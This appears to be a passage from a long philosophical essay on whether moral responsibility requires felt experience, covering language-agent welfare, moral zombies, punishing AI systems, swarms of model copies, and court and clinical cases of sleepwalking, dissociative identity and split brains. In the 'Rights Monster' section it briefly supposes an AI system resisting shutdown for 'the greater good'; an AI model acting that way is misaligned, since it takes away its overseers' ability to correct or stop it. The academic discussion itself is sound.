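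Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that beliefs and desires may be enough for welfare. Their main example is the language agent, a program that gives a language model a memory and a way of making plans. Park and colleagues built several of these in 2023 and put them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a file of sentences about what it had observed and what it wanted, and every night the language model used the file to plan the next day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

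Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences count as beliefs and desires on most philosophical theories of these states, because they have meaning and lead to the behaviour that such beliefs and desires normally cause. On one of the most popular theories of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Together, these theories imply that a successful party would be good for the agent, even if the agent felt nothing.

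Someone could reject this by adding consciousness as a further requirement for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with a series of imaginary cases. Suppose a philosophical zombie gets everything it wants. If it has no welfare, it seems strange that it would gain some by having a single, permanent experience of plain white. They also think that a constant mild pleasure, unrelated to anything the zombie did, would make no difference to whether its achievements counted toward its welfare.

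These cases are a problem for Lee because, on his view, the white experience makes the zombie a being for whom things can go well. They are less of a problem for someone who thinks the desires themselves have to involve feeling. On that view, the white experience makes no difference because it has nothing to do with what the zombie wants.

There are independent reasons to think that not every desire contributes to welfare. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on every radio he saw, even though doing so would do him no good. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* notes that many philosophers respond to such compulsions by counting only "genuine" desires, and that if genuine desires must involve felt experience, unfeeling machines have none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest instead that a desire is genuine if it works through ordinary reasoning about how to achieve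 one's goals, rather than bypassing that reasoning as an addiction does. A language agent could have desires of this kind. But if Quinn carefully planned his whole day to reach as many radios as possible, turning them on still wouldn't seem to do him any good, which suggests that the problem with his desire wasn't a lack of reasoning.

Other philosophers have also resisted the conclusion. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that sentience should remain a requirement. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare don't imply that current systems have any. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, points to an apparent tension in Peter Singer's view. Singer thought welfare required sentience, but at one time he also thought it consisted in fulfilled desires, which don't obviously require sentience.

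The third step is therefore plausible if "point of view" includes preferences, but disputed if it means felt experience. The original pump program seems to lack a point of view in either sense. It has a goal, but hardly anyone would say that a rise in the price of electricity was bad *for the program*.

### Moral zombies

Felt experience might also matter by allowing wrongdoers to understand what they have done. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that act exactly as moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity and betray their friends without joy or guilt. They could have awareness in Levy's sense, but Véliz argues that neither they nor algorithms could be moral agents.

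In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it is painful. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it does so for the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, it doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so she thinks it is following an instruction. People have what she calls an "internal moral lab". When they consider hurting someone, they imagine the pain, remember what pain is like, and flinch. A system without feelings could have a list of values with a number next to each, but in her view it couldn't value anything.

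She concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable. They are not autonomous because they can't endorse their goals or respond to reasons as reasons. For example, some colleges in the United States use algorithms to find poor people who might pay high fees for qualifications of little use. The algorithms can't wonder whether this is wrong and decide to look for more ethical work. They are not accountable because they can't recognise people's moral claims on them.

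Véliz's view of moral understanding, if right, supports a stronger conclusion than the argument from mattering does. A system that can't respond to moral reasons lacks part of the capacity for responsibility, so it would not even be answerable for a moral failure.

Véliz does not require the wrongdoer to have felt the same pain as the victim. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like. This makes the claim more plausible, but many wrongs cause no pain. A clerk who steals from an account may know that its owner will never notice. To understand why this is wrong, he needs to understand property and trust more than pain. The argument is therefore more convincing about cruelty than about theft. The flood is a mixed case, since it was bad partly because of how drowning feels and partly because the driver wanted to go on living.

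Psychopaths are Véliz's main real-world evidence. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show little guilt or sympathy, and she agrees with Levy that they are not full moral agents. This is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for full moral agency. But psychopaths feel pain, so their failure doesn't come from a complete lack of sentience. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary. She also cites a finding that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Because the people in that finding all feel some pain, the correlation is weak evidence about a being that feels none.

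Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is outdated. Users now regularly argue language models out of their plans, and Rousse complains that this is too easy. Véliz could reply that a model's plan changes without anything mattering to the model. This reply draws on her Humean view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that sentiments are needed too. But a functionalist can agree with Hume and add that a sentiment is whatever state moves an agent in the right way, so Véliz needs to show that the state must also be felt.

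She also replies to people who think that behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one. A programmer might tell a system never to make anyone cry, as a stand-in for not causing suffering. The system would then refuse to vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be another case nobody had thought of. This is a fair warning about rigid rules, but it does not explain why a moral zombie isn't a moral agent, because a moral zombie would by definition handle vaccinations as well as people do.

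### Punishment and repair

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to avoid the question of feeling altogether. On the standard definition, according to Brey (2014), moral agents can act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to, and they are responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders keep the idea of a moral agent but give up the requirement of responsibility. On their account, an agent is anything that:

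- responds to its surroundings;
- can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- can change the rules by which it does so.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much detail an observer uses to describe it. The observer also sets a threshold for acceptable results, which for software may be a number. An agent is morally good if all its actions meet the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

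If the pump program learns from experience, it could qualify. If the threshold is ten centimetres of water in the underpass, the program was an evil agent on the night of the flood, even though it had no feelings or other mental states. Animals and organisations can qualify in the same way.

Floridi and Sanders say that such an agent is accountable but not responsible. They use "accountable" to mean that the agent is the source of the good or evil, a much weaker sense than Shoemaker's. They think people can still censure it, for example by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it.

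Véliz objects that a moral agent just is something people can hold responsible. She also thinks punishing a robot would be "mere staging". Someone could lock it in a cell, but losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. The measures that Floridi and Sanders call censure look more like repair. An engineer who replaces a cracked valve that caused a flood isn't censuring the valve.

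A sanction may differ from a repair in how it changes behaviour. If the engineers rewrite the pump program's goal, they change its behaviour from outside. Suppose they instead charge a million pounds to its budget each time an underpass floods, and the program forecasts the charge and keeps the pumps on. This is closer to a fine, because it works through the goal the program already has. The program would also meet Schmitz and Bryson's requirement of responding to penalties, although they want human beings to remain accountable for what AI systems do.

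The charge is still not much like blame, because the program would treat it as one more price and flood the underpass whenever that was cheaper. Some people treat fines the same way, and others can fairly tell them they have missed the point, which is that they shouldn't have done what they were fined for. The improved pump program comes somewhat closer to something that can be blamed. If someone showed it that it had underestimated the danger to drivers, it would correct the error for the drivers' sake and not to avoid a charge. It could respond to the content of the criticism, but it might feel no guilt.

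Véliz also has a practical worry that if people blame algorithms, the designers and managers behind them may get away with recklessness. This is a good reason to be careful about what courts and companies do, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can't be to blame, since two people can both be guilty of the same crime. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between an AI system and an institution. They argue that these result from avoidable decisions about how to design both.

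### The Rights Monster

Even a system that feels something might not be the right kind of subject. In November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre argued in *The Rights Monster* that AI systems do not qualify for natural personhood, the status that gives human beings inalienable rights. They contrasted it with juristic personhood, which companies have for practical reasons. The traditional source of this distinction is Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on Church law, which is credited with the idea that a monastery is a fictional person, with different rights from a being that has a soul.

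Hoel and Aguirre give consciousness roughly the role that the soul had for Innocent. They argue that a natural person must have unified experience that lasts over time and can be strongly positive or negative. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and they argue that any consciousness these networks do have is the wrong kind to support personhood. In their view, this problem is getting worse as the most advanced systems come to resemble swarms.

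A company can run many copies of one model, which divide up a task and stop when they finish. Even if each copy had some experience, there might be no single subject who had all of it. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) compares AIs to ants and wasps, which serve a colony that may itself be intelligent without being conscious.

*The Rights Monster* is mainly about rights, but swarms also make sanctions difficult. Suppose a thousand copies of the improved pump program each control a different district, and the water company deletes the one that flooded the underpass. The others carry on with the same priorities, and an identical replacement could be running by morning. It would be hard to say who had suffered the penalty.

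At least one copy may still have been culpable. Sebo's imaginary agents can be complicit in a plan they share even though they last only a few seconds, but none of them could serve a ten-year sentence. Lasting experience may therefore matter more for punishment than for wrongdoing. A sanction might also work on the whole swarm by frustrating a goal that all its copies have. It would then depend on their preferences rather than on one stream of experience.

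Some writers on AI personhood do not give experience this role. Ward concentrates on agency, self-awareness and the ability to understand other minds in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, and finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive. Hoel announced *The Rights Monster* on 2 December 2026 in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, too recently for critics to have published detailed replies.

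Part of Hoel and Aguirre's argument is the fear that rights for AI would lead to a loss of human control. Alexander and Simon disagree in an earlier paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026). They argue that US law could recognise a future AI system as a natural person and still allow others to switch it off, provided that they saved its state and could restart it. They think permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This answers the worry about control but does not address the argument about consciousness.

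Hoel wants engineers to make sure that AI systems are not conscious, for instance by making their designs more like a lookup table, which pairs each input with an output. If accountability requires felt experience, such systems could never be accountable. He thinks a system that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down. But he acknowledges that it might resist for other reasons, such as a belief that staying on would serve the greater good. A threat to shut it down could then influence it through its goals, even if it felt nothing.

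### Infants and companies

Mattering and the capacity for responsibility can each exist without the other. A newborn baby can feel pain and is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. But nobody thinks she is to blame for keeping her parents awake.

Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, tries to work out when this changes. He argues that the most basic kind of moral agency requires desires about other people's mental states, such as wanting someone to be happy. He tentatively concludes that children have such desires from about eighteen months, around when they start pretend play and recognise themselves in mirrors. The ability to guide and justify one's conduct by moral reasons comes later, at about three and a half at the earliest. Psychologists dispute these ages, and children vary. But if Nailer is even roughly right, children have felt experience long before either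 kind of moral agency.

Nailer also uses a very mild notion of blame. Blaming a basic moral agent means taking a negative attitude towards it for acting out of ill will, and need not involve punishment. A two-year-old who pinches his sister because he wants her to cry might deserve a little of this blame. So might an unfeeling system that wanted people to suffer, if such a thing is possible, since this kind of blame doesn't have to affect its target.

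Companies are the opposite case. As Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, people generally see companies as moral agents that can be responsible for what they do. The water company might be to blame for giving its program a goal that ignored people's safety. But few people think a company matters for its own sake. If the owners closed it down and every employee, customer and investor did just as well elsewhere, there would be no one to feel sorry for.

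Courts nevertheless fine companies, and victims demand apologies from them. Someone who believes that accountability requires felt experience could say that this is a useful fiction, or that a fine affects a company through its owners and staff, who can feel it. Otherwise, they must accept that having aims and something to lose is enough for accountability. The appeal to owners and staff wouldn't make the pump program accountable, because it has no owners or staff who act as its members and could feel a fine on its behalf.

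## Clinical and court cases of divided or absent selves

Most of the people in the arguments so far are invented. Doctors and judges have dealt with real people whose awareness or unity failed, and their decisions are a useful check on what philosophers say about Marta or the hyper-married couple. The check is only rough, because a court has to decide what to do with a defendant as well as whether he is to blame.

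### A killing during sleep

Kenneth Parks was 23, worked ten-hour days and had lost money betting on horses. He stole about $30,000 from his employer, who found out and dismissed him. Chief Justice Lamer describes what followed in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992). Parks got on well with his parents-in-law, who knew about his troubles and supported him, and he was due at their house for supper on 24 May 1987 to discuss solutions. Early that morning he drove 23 kilometres to their home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people and that it was all his fault.

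His lawyer, Edwardh (2004), adds in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* that he had fallen asleep in front of the television. He put on his shoes and jacket before going out, but he left the front door open, which he never did. Most of the route was superhighway.

Five medical experts, sceptical at first, testified for the defence that Parks had been sleepwalking. They said that a sleepwalker can't form an intention, understand what he is doing or stop himself, and that nobody can make a plan while awake and then carry it out asleep. One of them explained that in deep sleep the cortex, which controls thinking and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma", while older parts of the brain can still let a person move about and react to things. The prosecution had its own experts in the courtroom but called none of them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted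 murder, and the Supreme Court upheld both verdicts.

Lawyers call this condition automatism. *R. v. Parks* followed an earlier Canadian case that defined it as the state of someone who, "though capable of action, is not conscious of what he is doing" (quoted in *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism*). Justice La Forest pointed out that automatism is not strictly a defence, because the prosecution always has to prove that the accused acted voluntarily. In Parks's case it couldn't. In law, then, Parks had done nothing that needed an excuse, because he had performed no voluntary act.

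The case is strong evidence that complex, goal-directed behaviour isn't enough for culpability, but much weaker evidence about what else is required, because several possible requirements were missing at once. Parks apparently did not represent himself as attacking anyone. His affection for his mother-in-law had no effect on what he did. If the experts were right, he probably felt little or nothing. Levy attributes the excuse to lost integration, citing Parks's failure to respond to his mother-in-law's cries, but a requirement of self-representation or felt experience would explain the acquittal just as well.

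His words at the police station show that he had a first-person thought about the killing almost as soon as it was over, and that he blamed himself for it. If the verdict was right, regarding an act as one's own afterwards doesn't make a person culpable for it.

An English court reached a different verdict on a similar attack. Burgess and a friend fell asleep watching a video, and she woke to a blow on the head and saw him about to hit her with the video recorder. He said he remembered nothing. This time a defence expert agreed that sleepwalking was a pathological condition and could recur, and Burgess was found not guilty by reason of insanity, a verdict that allows a court to detain someone in hospital. Neither man was held to blame, and the verdicts differ because of the medical evidence and because insanity law exists partly to protect the public, not because Burgess and Parks differed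 in how much they knew at the time.

The Canadian judges worried about safety too. Lamer wanted the trial judge to consider an order, such as one requiring Parks to report to a sleep specialist, even though the experts thought there was practically no chance of another attack. Most of his colleagues refused to restrict the liberty of an acquitted man. Spitz and Grant (1993) complain in *R. v. Parks* that the judgments left the line between the two verdicts no clearer than before.

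In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the cases of two men who became violent after voluntarily taking drugs and who argued that they had been in a state of automatism. The Court upheld the acquittals of one and a new trial for the other. Someone who knows that a drug could make him violent may still be to blame for taking it, and so indirectly for the attack, even if he was not aware of anything during the attack.

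### Which personality is the defendant?

In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a person reports two or more identities that take control at different times, usually with gaps in memory between them. Unlike Parks, the person is awake, and whichever identity is in control can apparently think "I am doing this". But the identities don't seem to be integrated with one another.

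Hindley (1994), in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer and Multiple Personality Disorder*, imagines a man with two identities. Abe is gentle and in control most of the time. Bob is aggressive and knows about Abe, but Abe doesn't know about Bob and can't control him. He only notices that he has blackouts and comes round in strange circumstances. Suppose Bob attacks a stranger. A court could ask:

- whether Bob, the identity in control, knew what he was doing;
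- whether Abe, the "host" who is usually in control, knew or could have stopped it;
- what each of them could understand and control, which still leaves the problem of combining the answers.

An Ohio court asked about the identity in control when Roberta Grimsley drove with more than twice the blood alcohol level at which the law presumed drunkenness. The prosecution did not dispute her psychiatric evidence that she had multiple personalities. She said that news of a lump on her breast had made her change from Robin, her primary personality, into Jennifer, who was impulsive and had a drinking problem. She argued that Robin had not been conscious of the driving and could not have prevented it.

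In *State v. Grimsley*, Judge Black (1982) rejected the argument. "There was only one person driving the car," he wrote, and he found nothing to suggest that Jennifer was unconscious or acting involuntarily. The court reversed the conviction, but only because the trial judge had wrongly refused Grimsley a jury. The decision has limited relevance to culpability because the court treated drunken driving as an offence that requires no guilty state of mind. However, the court also rejected Grimsley's insanity defence, finding no proof that either Robin or Jennifer was unable to know that driving drunk was wrong or to refrain from it.

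A federal appeals court took the other side in a kidnapping case, *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (Holloway, 1993). In May 1991 a nurse named Bridget Denny-Shaffer walked into a hospital in New Mexico, said she was a medical student, and left with a newborn boy hidden under her arm. She drove to her former boyfriend's house in Texas and told him the baby was his, bringing a human placenta in a bag to convince him. The police found the boy 13 days after she took him.

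Experts for both sides diagnosed Denny-Shaffer with multiple personality disorder. They also agreed that the host identity, Gidget, had not consciously taken part in the abduction, and that an adolescent identity called Rina had been in control, perhaps along with another called Bridget. The trial judge refused to consider insanity because nobody had shown that Rina or Bridget couldn't tell that the act was wrong. He sentenced Denny-Shaffer to 63 months in prison. The appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, in which a jury would decide whether Gidget had been able to appreciate what was happening.

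Holloway mostly argued that courts should interpret an unclear statute in the defendant's favour. He didn't explain why the identity that spends the most time in control should count as the defendant. A second judge, Logan, thought the best psychiatric account of who the individual is supported that view. But time seems the wrong measure. If Bob gradually took over for most of each week, he would become the host, and Abe could then be excused for his own crimes because Bob was absent when they were committed.

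The host test is also ambiguous about how many people there are. The appeals court did not let prosecutors argue that Gidget had aided and abetted Rina, because nobody can aid and abet herself. But if Gidget and Rina are one person, it is unclear why Gidget's ignorance should cancel out what Rina knew.

Logan was more doubtful than Holloway about Gidget's innocence. Someone had pretended to be pregnant for months, apparently scouted hospitals, collected baby clothes and stolen a placenta. Logan thought a jury could see this as the work of a highly educated nurse desperate to keep her boyfriend. Gidget also seemed to have been aware of the baby at times afterwards. The government's own expert thought Denny-Shaffer was not faking, but the evidence about which identity knew what comes largely from her, and a defendant in her position has a strong motive to say that her usual self knew nothing.

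Hawaii's courts came closest to asking about every identity. In *State v. Rodrigues* (1984), experts described up to three. The first understood right and wrong but couldn't control the second. The second also understood, but the experts disagreed about whether he could control himself. The third didn't care about right and wrong. The judge acquitted Rodrigues before trial, and the state's supreme court sent the case back for a jury to decide, without saying how jurors should reach a verdict if they judged the three identities differently. The legal scholar Elyn Saks has argued that a person with the disorder should generally not be responsible unless all her identities went along with the crime, since prison would otherwise punish innocent identities. The government's expert in Denny-Shaffer's case warned that if every identity had to be aware of an act, hardly anyone with the disorder could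 be responsible for anything.

Some courts have kept juries from hearing evidence of dissociative identity disorder. Ellington (1998) describes the case of William Greene, whom state professionals had treated for the disorder for almost three years before he was charged with indecent liberties and kidnapping. The trial court excluded all evidence of the disorder. Washington's supreme court agreed with that decision in 1999, partly because there was no accepted method for judging responsibility from the diagnosis. A West Virginia court excluded similar evidence in 2000 for lack of scientific support, according to MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder*.

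The Ohio test is easiest to defend if culpability requires only self-representation, because Jennifer presumably knew that she was driving. If culpability requires integration, the answer depends on how separate the identities are. If nothing Robin knew or valued could have affected Jennifer's decision, there is at least some reason to treat them as two agents. Psychologists have tested part of this separation by studying memory.

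### Whether memories pass between identities

Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues first had one identity learn a list of words. The patient then switched to a second identity, which reported no memory of this and learned another list from the same categories. When asked to recall its own list, the second identity also produced some words from the first list, and two hours later it recognised others from that list.

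Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, used personal details because critics could say that word lists are too trivial for anyone to keep from another identity. They recruited eleven women with the disorder, but one found switching on demand too strenuous and another did not report amnesia, which left nine. Each chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that did not. Both identities answered questions about personal details such as their favourite food and the names of their friends.

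Two weeks later, the identity that reported amnesia learned three target words, then had to press "yes" when one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for any other word. Some of the other words were irrelevant, some were the identity's own details, and some were details that only the other identity had given. People tend to be slightly slower to say "no" to a word that means something to them. If the amnesia were complete, the other identity's details should have caused no more delay than irrelevant words.

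Patients were slower to reject the other identity's details than irrelevant words, averaging 487 milliseconds compared with 462. Their own details took 491. The 27 healthy women in the comparison group showed no such difference for the words that stood in for another identity's details. Another 23 women, all amateur actors, were told to fake the disorder and hide their recognition. They failed to hide it, and the other identity's details slowed them about as much as they slowed the patients.

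Nine patients is a very small sample, and the difference between their responses to their own details and to irrelevant words, which was supposed to show that the test worked, was not statistically reliable. A delay of 25 milliseconds shows that a word had registered, but not that the patient could have brought the fact to mind, which Levy's kind of awareness requires. Huntjens and colleagues conclude that information passed between identities without the patients realising it. They do not accuse the patients of lying, and they say the official definition of the disorder should describe the amnesia as subjective.

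In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy, Huntjens and colleagues (2021) tested memory more directly. In the first study, 12 patients heard one story in each of two identities, repeating every sentence as though it were happening to them. In the second, 14 patients carried out different tasks in each identity, such as drawing shapes or filling cups with water. The researchers then tested the identity that had gone first. Actors faking the disorder did the same, and other people took part in one or both halves without switching.

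| Share of sentences recognised | Patients | Actors faking amnesia | People who missed the second half | People who had both halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First story | 67% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Second story | 35% | 1% | 2% | 88% |
| First set of tasks | 79% | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Second set of tasks | 38% | 3% | 10% | 95% |

All the patients said they had no memory of what the other identity had done. They recognised far too much of it for that to be literally true, but far less than people who had experienced everything as themselves. Without prompts, they recalled only 8% of the second story, though they recalled just 20% of the first. In a correction to the first study, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2026) doubled the reported variation in the patients' recognition of the second story. Some patients may therefore have much stronger barriers than others, so a court can't infer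 from the average how strong a particular defendant's barriers are.

The actors' results are weak evidence that the patients were not simply pretending, since the actors denied nearly everything. But in person, a researcher who did not know who was who could not reliably tell the actors from the patients by how amnesic they seemed, although in the second study she was more likely to rate the actors as faking. The actors had practised for a week or two with a $50 voucher as the prize, and a defendant has much more to gain.

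*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, a 2025 review, concludes that twenty years of objective tests count against the idea that DID splits a personality into sealed compartments. This makes it harder to regard Robin and Jennifer as two agents. They look more like the charity treasurer who fixed prices at work and never compared his two roles, except that they sincerely believe they can't make the comparison. That belief could still matter, because someone convinced that she can't access a memory may not try to recall it. The tests also provide little evidence about control, since Gidget might have had some of Rina's memories but been unable to stop her.

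### Forgetting a crime

Grimsley had also argued that Robin could barely remember the drive. Black replied that if this were an excuse, courts would have to excuse every defendant whose memory of a crime was blocked. Courts elsewhere generally agree that amnesia for a crime is not an excuse in itself. In 1959 Guenther Podola, who had shot a London detective, said he had lost all memory of events before his arrest. A jury did not believe him. The appeal court held that he would have been fit to stand trial even if the amnesia had been real, and he was hanged.

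The rule makes sense, because culpability depends on what someone knew at the time. If a man carefully plans a robbery, then hits his head while escaping and forgets it, he still knew what he was doing during the robbery. This is also a reason to reject Locke's view that a person isn't responsible for an act they have lost all consciousness of. The rule also reflects practical concerns. Amnesia is easy to fake, so courts would have reason to ignore it even if Locke were right.

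Memory loss can still be evidence of something that does excuse. Burgess's claim that he remembered nothing fitted the theory that he was asleep when he hit his friend. The claim would not have been enough without medical evidence, since drunk people can act deliberately and remember none of it the next day.

*Dissociative amnesia with fugue following a suicide attempt* (Alfahal, Hassan and Alowais, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man who could not recall his name, nationality or life history, though his language and general cognition were largely intact. He had committed no crime, but if such a man stole another patient's wallet, his memory loss would be a poor excuse, because he could still know that he was taking it and that it wasn't his. The self-representation that culpability might require therefore seems to be much less than a life story. If he had stolen something before his illness,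 he might be as culpable for it as ever, but he couldn't explain why he did it and so couldn't answer for it in the ordinary way.

### Two hemispheres and one person

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of space and has finer control over the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, when the word "key" was flashed on the left, a patient would often say he had seen nothing while using his left hand to pick out a key from a set of hidden objects.

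In another of Gazzaniga's experiments, a patient was shown a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and one of a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the chicken claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had no access to the real reason for the second choice, but instead of saying he didn't know, he gave a plausible reason and apparently believed it.

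Outside the laboratory, most split-brain patients seem like anyone else. They hold conversations, cook meals and keep appointments. Because their eyes and head move, both hemispheres usually get the same information. A few have periods, mostly soon after surgery, when one hand interferes with what the other is doing.

*Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) questioned the classic results by testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. Wherever a shape appeared in their field of vision, both patients could report that it had appeared and indicate where, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

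The results don't establish that conclusion. Other researchers replied that the hemispheres might have been cueing each other, for example through small movements that both could detect. Some connections deeper in the brain also survive the operation. Two perceivers who share a body and can signal to each other might do as well on these tests as one perceiver with a divided view. Results from two patients who had the operation many years earlier also can't show what happens in general.

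More recent work suggests that very few connections may be enough to preserve unity between the hemispheres. In 2025, Santander and colleagues reported brain scans of people whose corpus callosum had been partly or completely cut. After complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated. But in a patient who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, coordination was close to normal, and tests found no sign of a split. This finding needs repeating because it comes from only one such patient.

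In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a complete split-brain operation leaves a patient with two minds, each with its own experiences and intentions, but that the patient is still one person. In her view, neither mind thinks of itself as one of two. Each uses "I" to mean the whole human being and treats whatever that human being does as its own action. Other people can therefore hold the patient responsible as one person.

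If Schechter is right, responsibility does not require a *single* stream of felt experience, the third condition introduced at the start. If Pinto and colleagues are right, split-brain patients have a single stream, so they don't test that condition. Either way, these patients are not evidence that responsibility is possible without any felt experience.

Schechter's view works well for most of what patients do, because both minds usually know about the act and have the same values. It is less convincing when only one of them understands the act. Suppose a patient's left hand signs a letter that cheats his sister, and only his right hemisphere has seen it. It would be fair for her to ask him to explain, since he is the only person who could. But the answer would come from his left hemisphere, which knew nothing about the letter, so he could be unable to give his real reason and might sincerely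 invent one, as the story of the shovel suggests.

### Thoughts that seem to come from someone else

Some people with schizophrenia say that another person's thoughts are in their minds. In 1970, the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into her mind as if he were projecting them onto a screen. She believed that the thoughts were in her own mind but that she was not the one thinking them. She did not think she was hearing his voice.

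George Graham and G. Lynn Stephens explain this by distinguishing two ways a thought can be someone's own. It can occur in her mind, and she can be its author. Usually both are true, but thought insertion suggests that a person can sense that a thought is in her mind without sensing that she produced it. This is a problem for Farina's argument that responsibility requires a sense that "this experience is mine," because the woman has that sense but lacks the sense of having produced the thought, which seems more relevant to blame.

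Patients who experience a thought as someone else's may still be to blame for acting on it. Suppose a man experiences the thought "Push him" as coming from a neighbour, and then pushes someone off a kerb. He may know that he is the one pushing. According to the psychiatrist Beahrs, people are liable to punishment only if they know what they are doing and why, and could choose otherwise. The man might not meet these conditions if he believed that the neighbour controlled him or that the push would save a life. If he believed neither, the thought's apparent origin would be a weak excuse, since people often get bad ideas from others and are responsible for acting on them.

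It is harder to decide whether the thought reflects one of his attitudes. His own brain presumably produced it, so his denial that he authored it can't settle the question. But if it horrifies him and fits nothing else he believes or wants, we have little reason to hold it against him. Gazzaniga's patient made the opposite mistake when he confidently explained a choice whose real cause he didn't know. People can feel that they authored more or less than they did, so the feeling is an unreliable guide to what they have done.

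## Experiments on the sense of agency and on when people blame

Healthy people can also be wrong about what they have done, and psychologists can cause such mistakes on purpose. Their experiments study the sense of agency, a person's feeling that she controls her actions and their results. Other researchers study what leads observers to blame someone. These are different questions, because people who judge a driver after a crash can't feel his sense of control and may not care about it.

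### Owning a rubber hand

Metzinger uses the rubber hand illusion as part of his evidence that the brain models the body. The illusion concerns ownership rather than control, since the rubber hand does not move. In the original 1998 experiment, the experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand with paintbrushes for ten minutes. Eight of the ten participants wrote about the rubber hand as theirs when describing the experience in their own words.

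A second experiment showed that the timing of the strokes affected the illusion. When the two brushes moved together, participants felt the illusion for 42% of the session on average, and afterwards they misjudged the position of their own hand by 23 millimetres towards the rubber one. When the brushes were slightly out of time, the illusion lasted for 7% of the session and the error was 13 millimetres in the other direction.

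People in such an experiment can often guess what they are supposed to feel. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand* (2020), Lush, Botan and colleagues measured how strongly 353 students responded to hypnotic suggestion and then gave them the rubber hand test. The more suggestible students reported a stronger illusion. Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the variation in the students' reports and 2% of the variation in where they felt their hand to be. Lush and colleagues think that some people can unknowingly give themselves the experience a task seems to call for, and that these students were doing this rather than pretending.

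In *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Slater and Ehrsson (2022) reanalysed the same data. At every level of suggestibility, students reported a stronger illusion when the brushes moved together, and the timing mattered two to three times as much as suggestibility or expectation. Lush and Seth (2022), replying to an earlier critique, maintained that suggestion explains the reports at least in part. Both claims could be true. Suggestion seems to strengthen the illusion in some people, but it doesn't explain well why a small delay between the two brushes nearly eliminates it.

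Errors in judging hand position may not measure the same thing as people's reports that the rubber hand feels like theirs. *The Rubber Hand Illusion* describes an experiment in which just looking at the rubber hand shifted people's sense of where their own hand was as much as well-timed stroking did, but only the stroking made the rubber hand feel like theirs.

### Walking while sitting down

Virtual reality lets researchers give people a whole virtual body and make it move. Kokkinara, Kilteni and colleagues (2016), in *First Person Perspective of Seated Participants Over a Walking Virtual Body*, gave headsets to 28 people, each seated on a stool, and told them to move only their heads. When participants looked down, they saw a life-sized virtual body where their own should have been. The body walked out of a cabin and through a mountain landscape for four minutes, climbing a hill on the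 way. Each participant also went on the same walk with the virtual body about a metre to their left.

After each walk, participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. One false statement was that their own movements had caused the virtual legs to move. They agreed with it much more when they saw the virtual body from a first-person viewpoint. In the researchers' statistical model, that viewpoint multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 80, but with so few participants the true figure could easily be 20 or 300.

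The feeling of walking turned out to be different from the feeling of causing the steps. For half the participants, the view swayed as a walker's head does. The swaying made them feel less like the cause of the steps, but if anything it strengthened the feeling of walking when the body was beside them.

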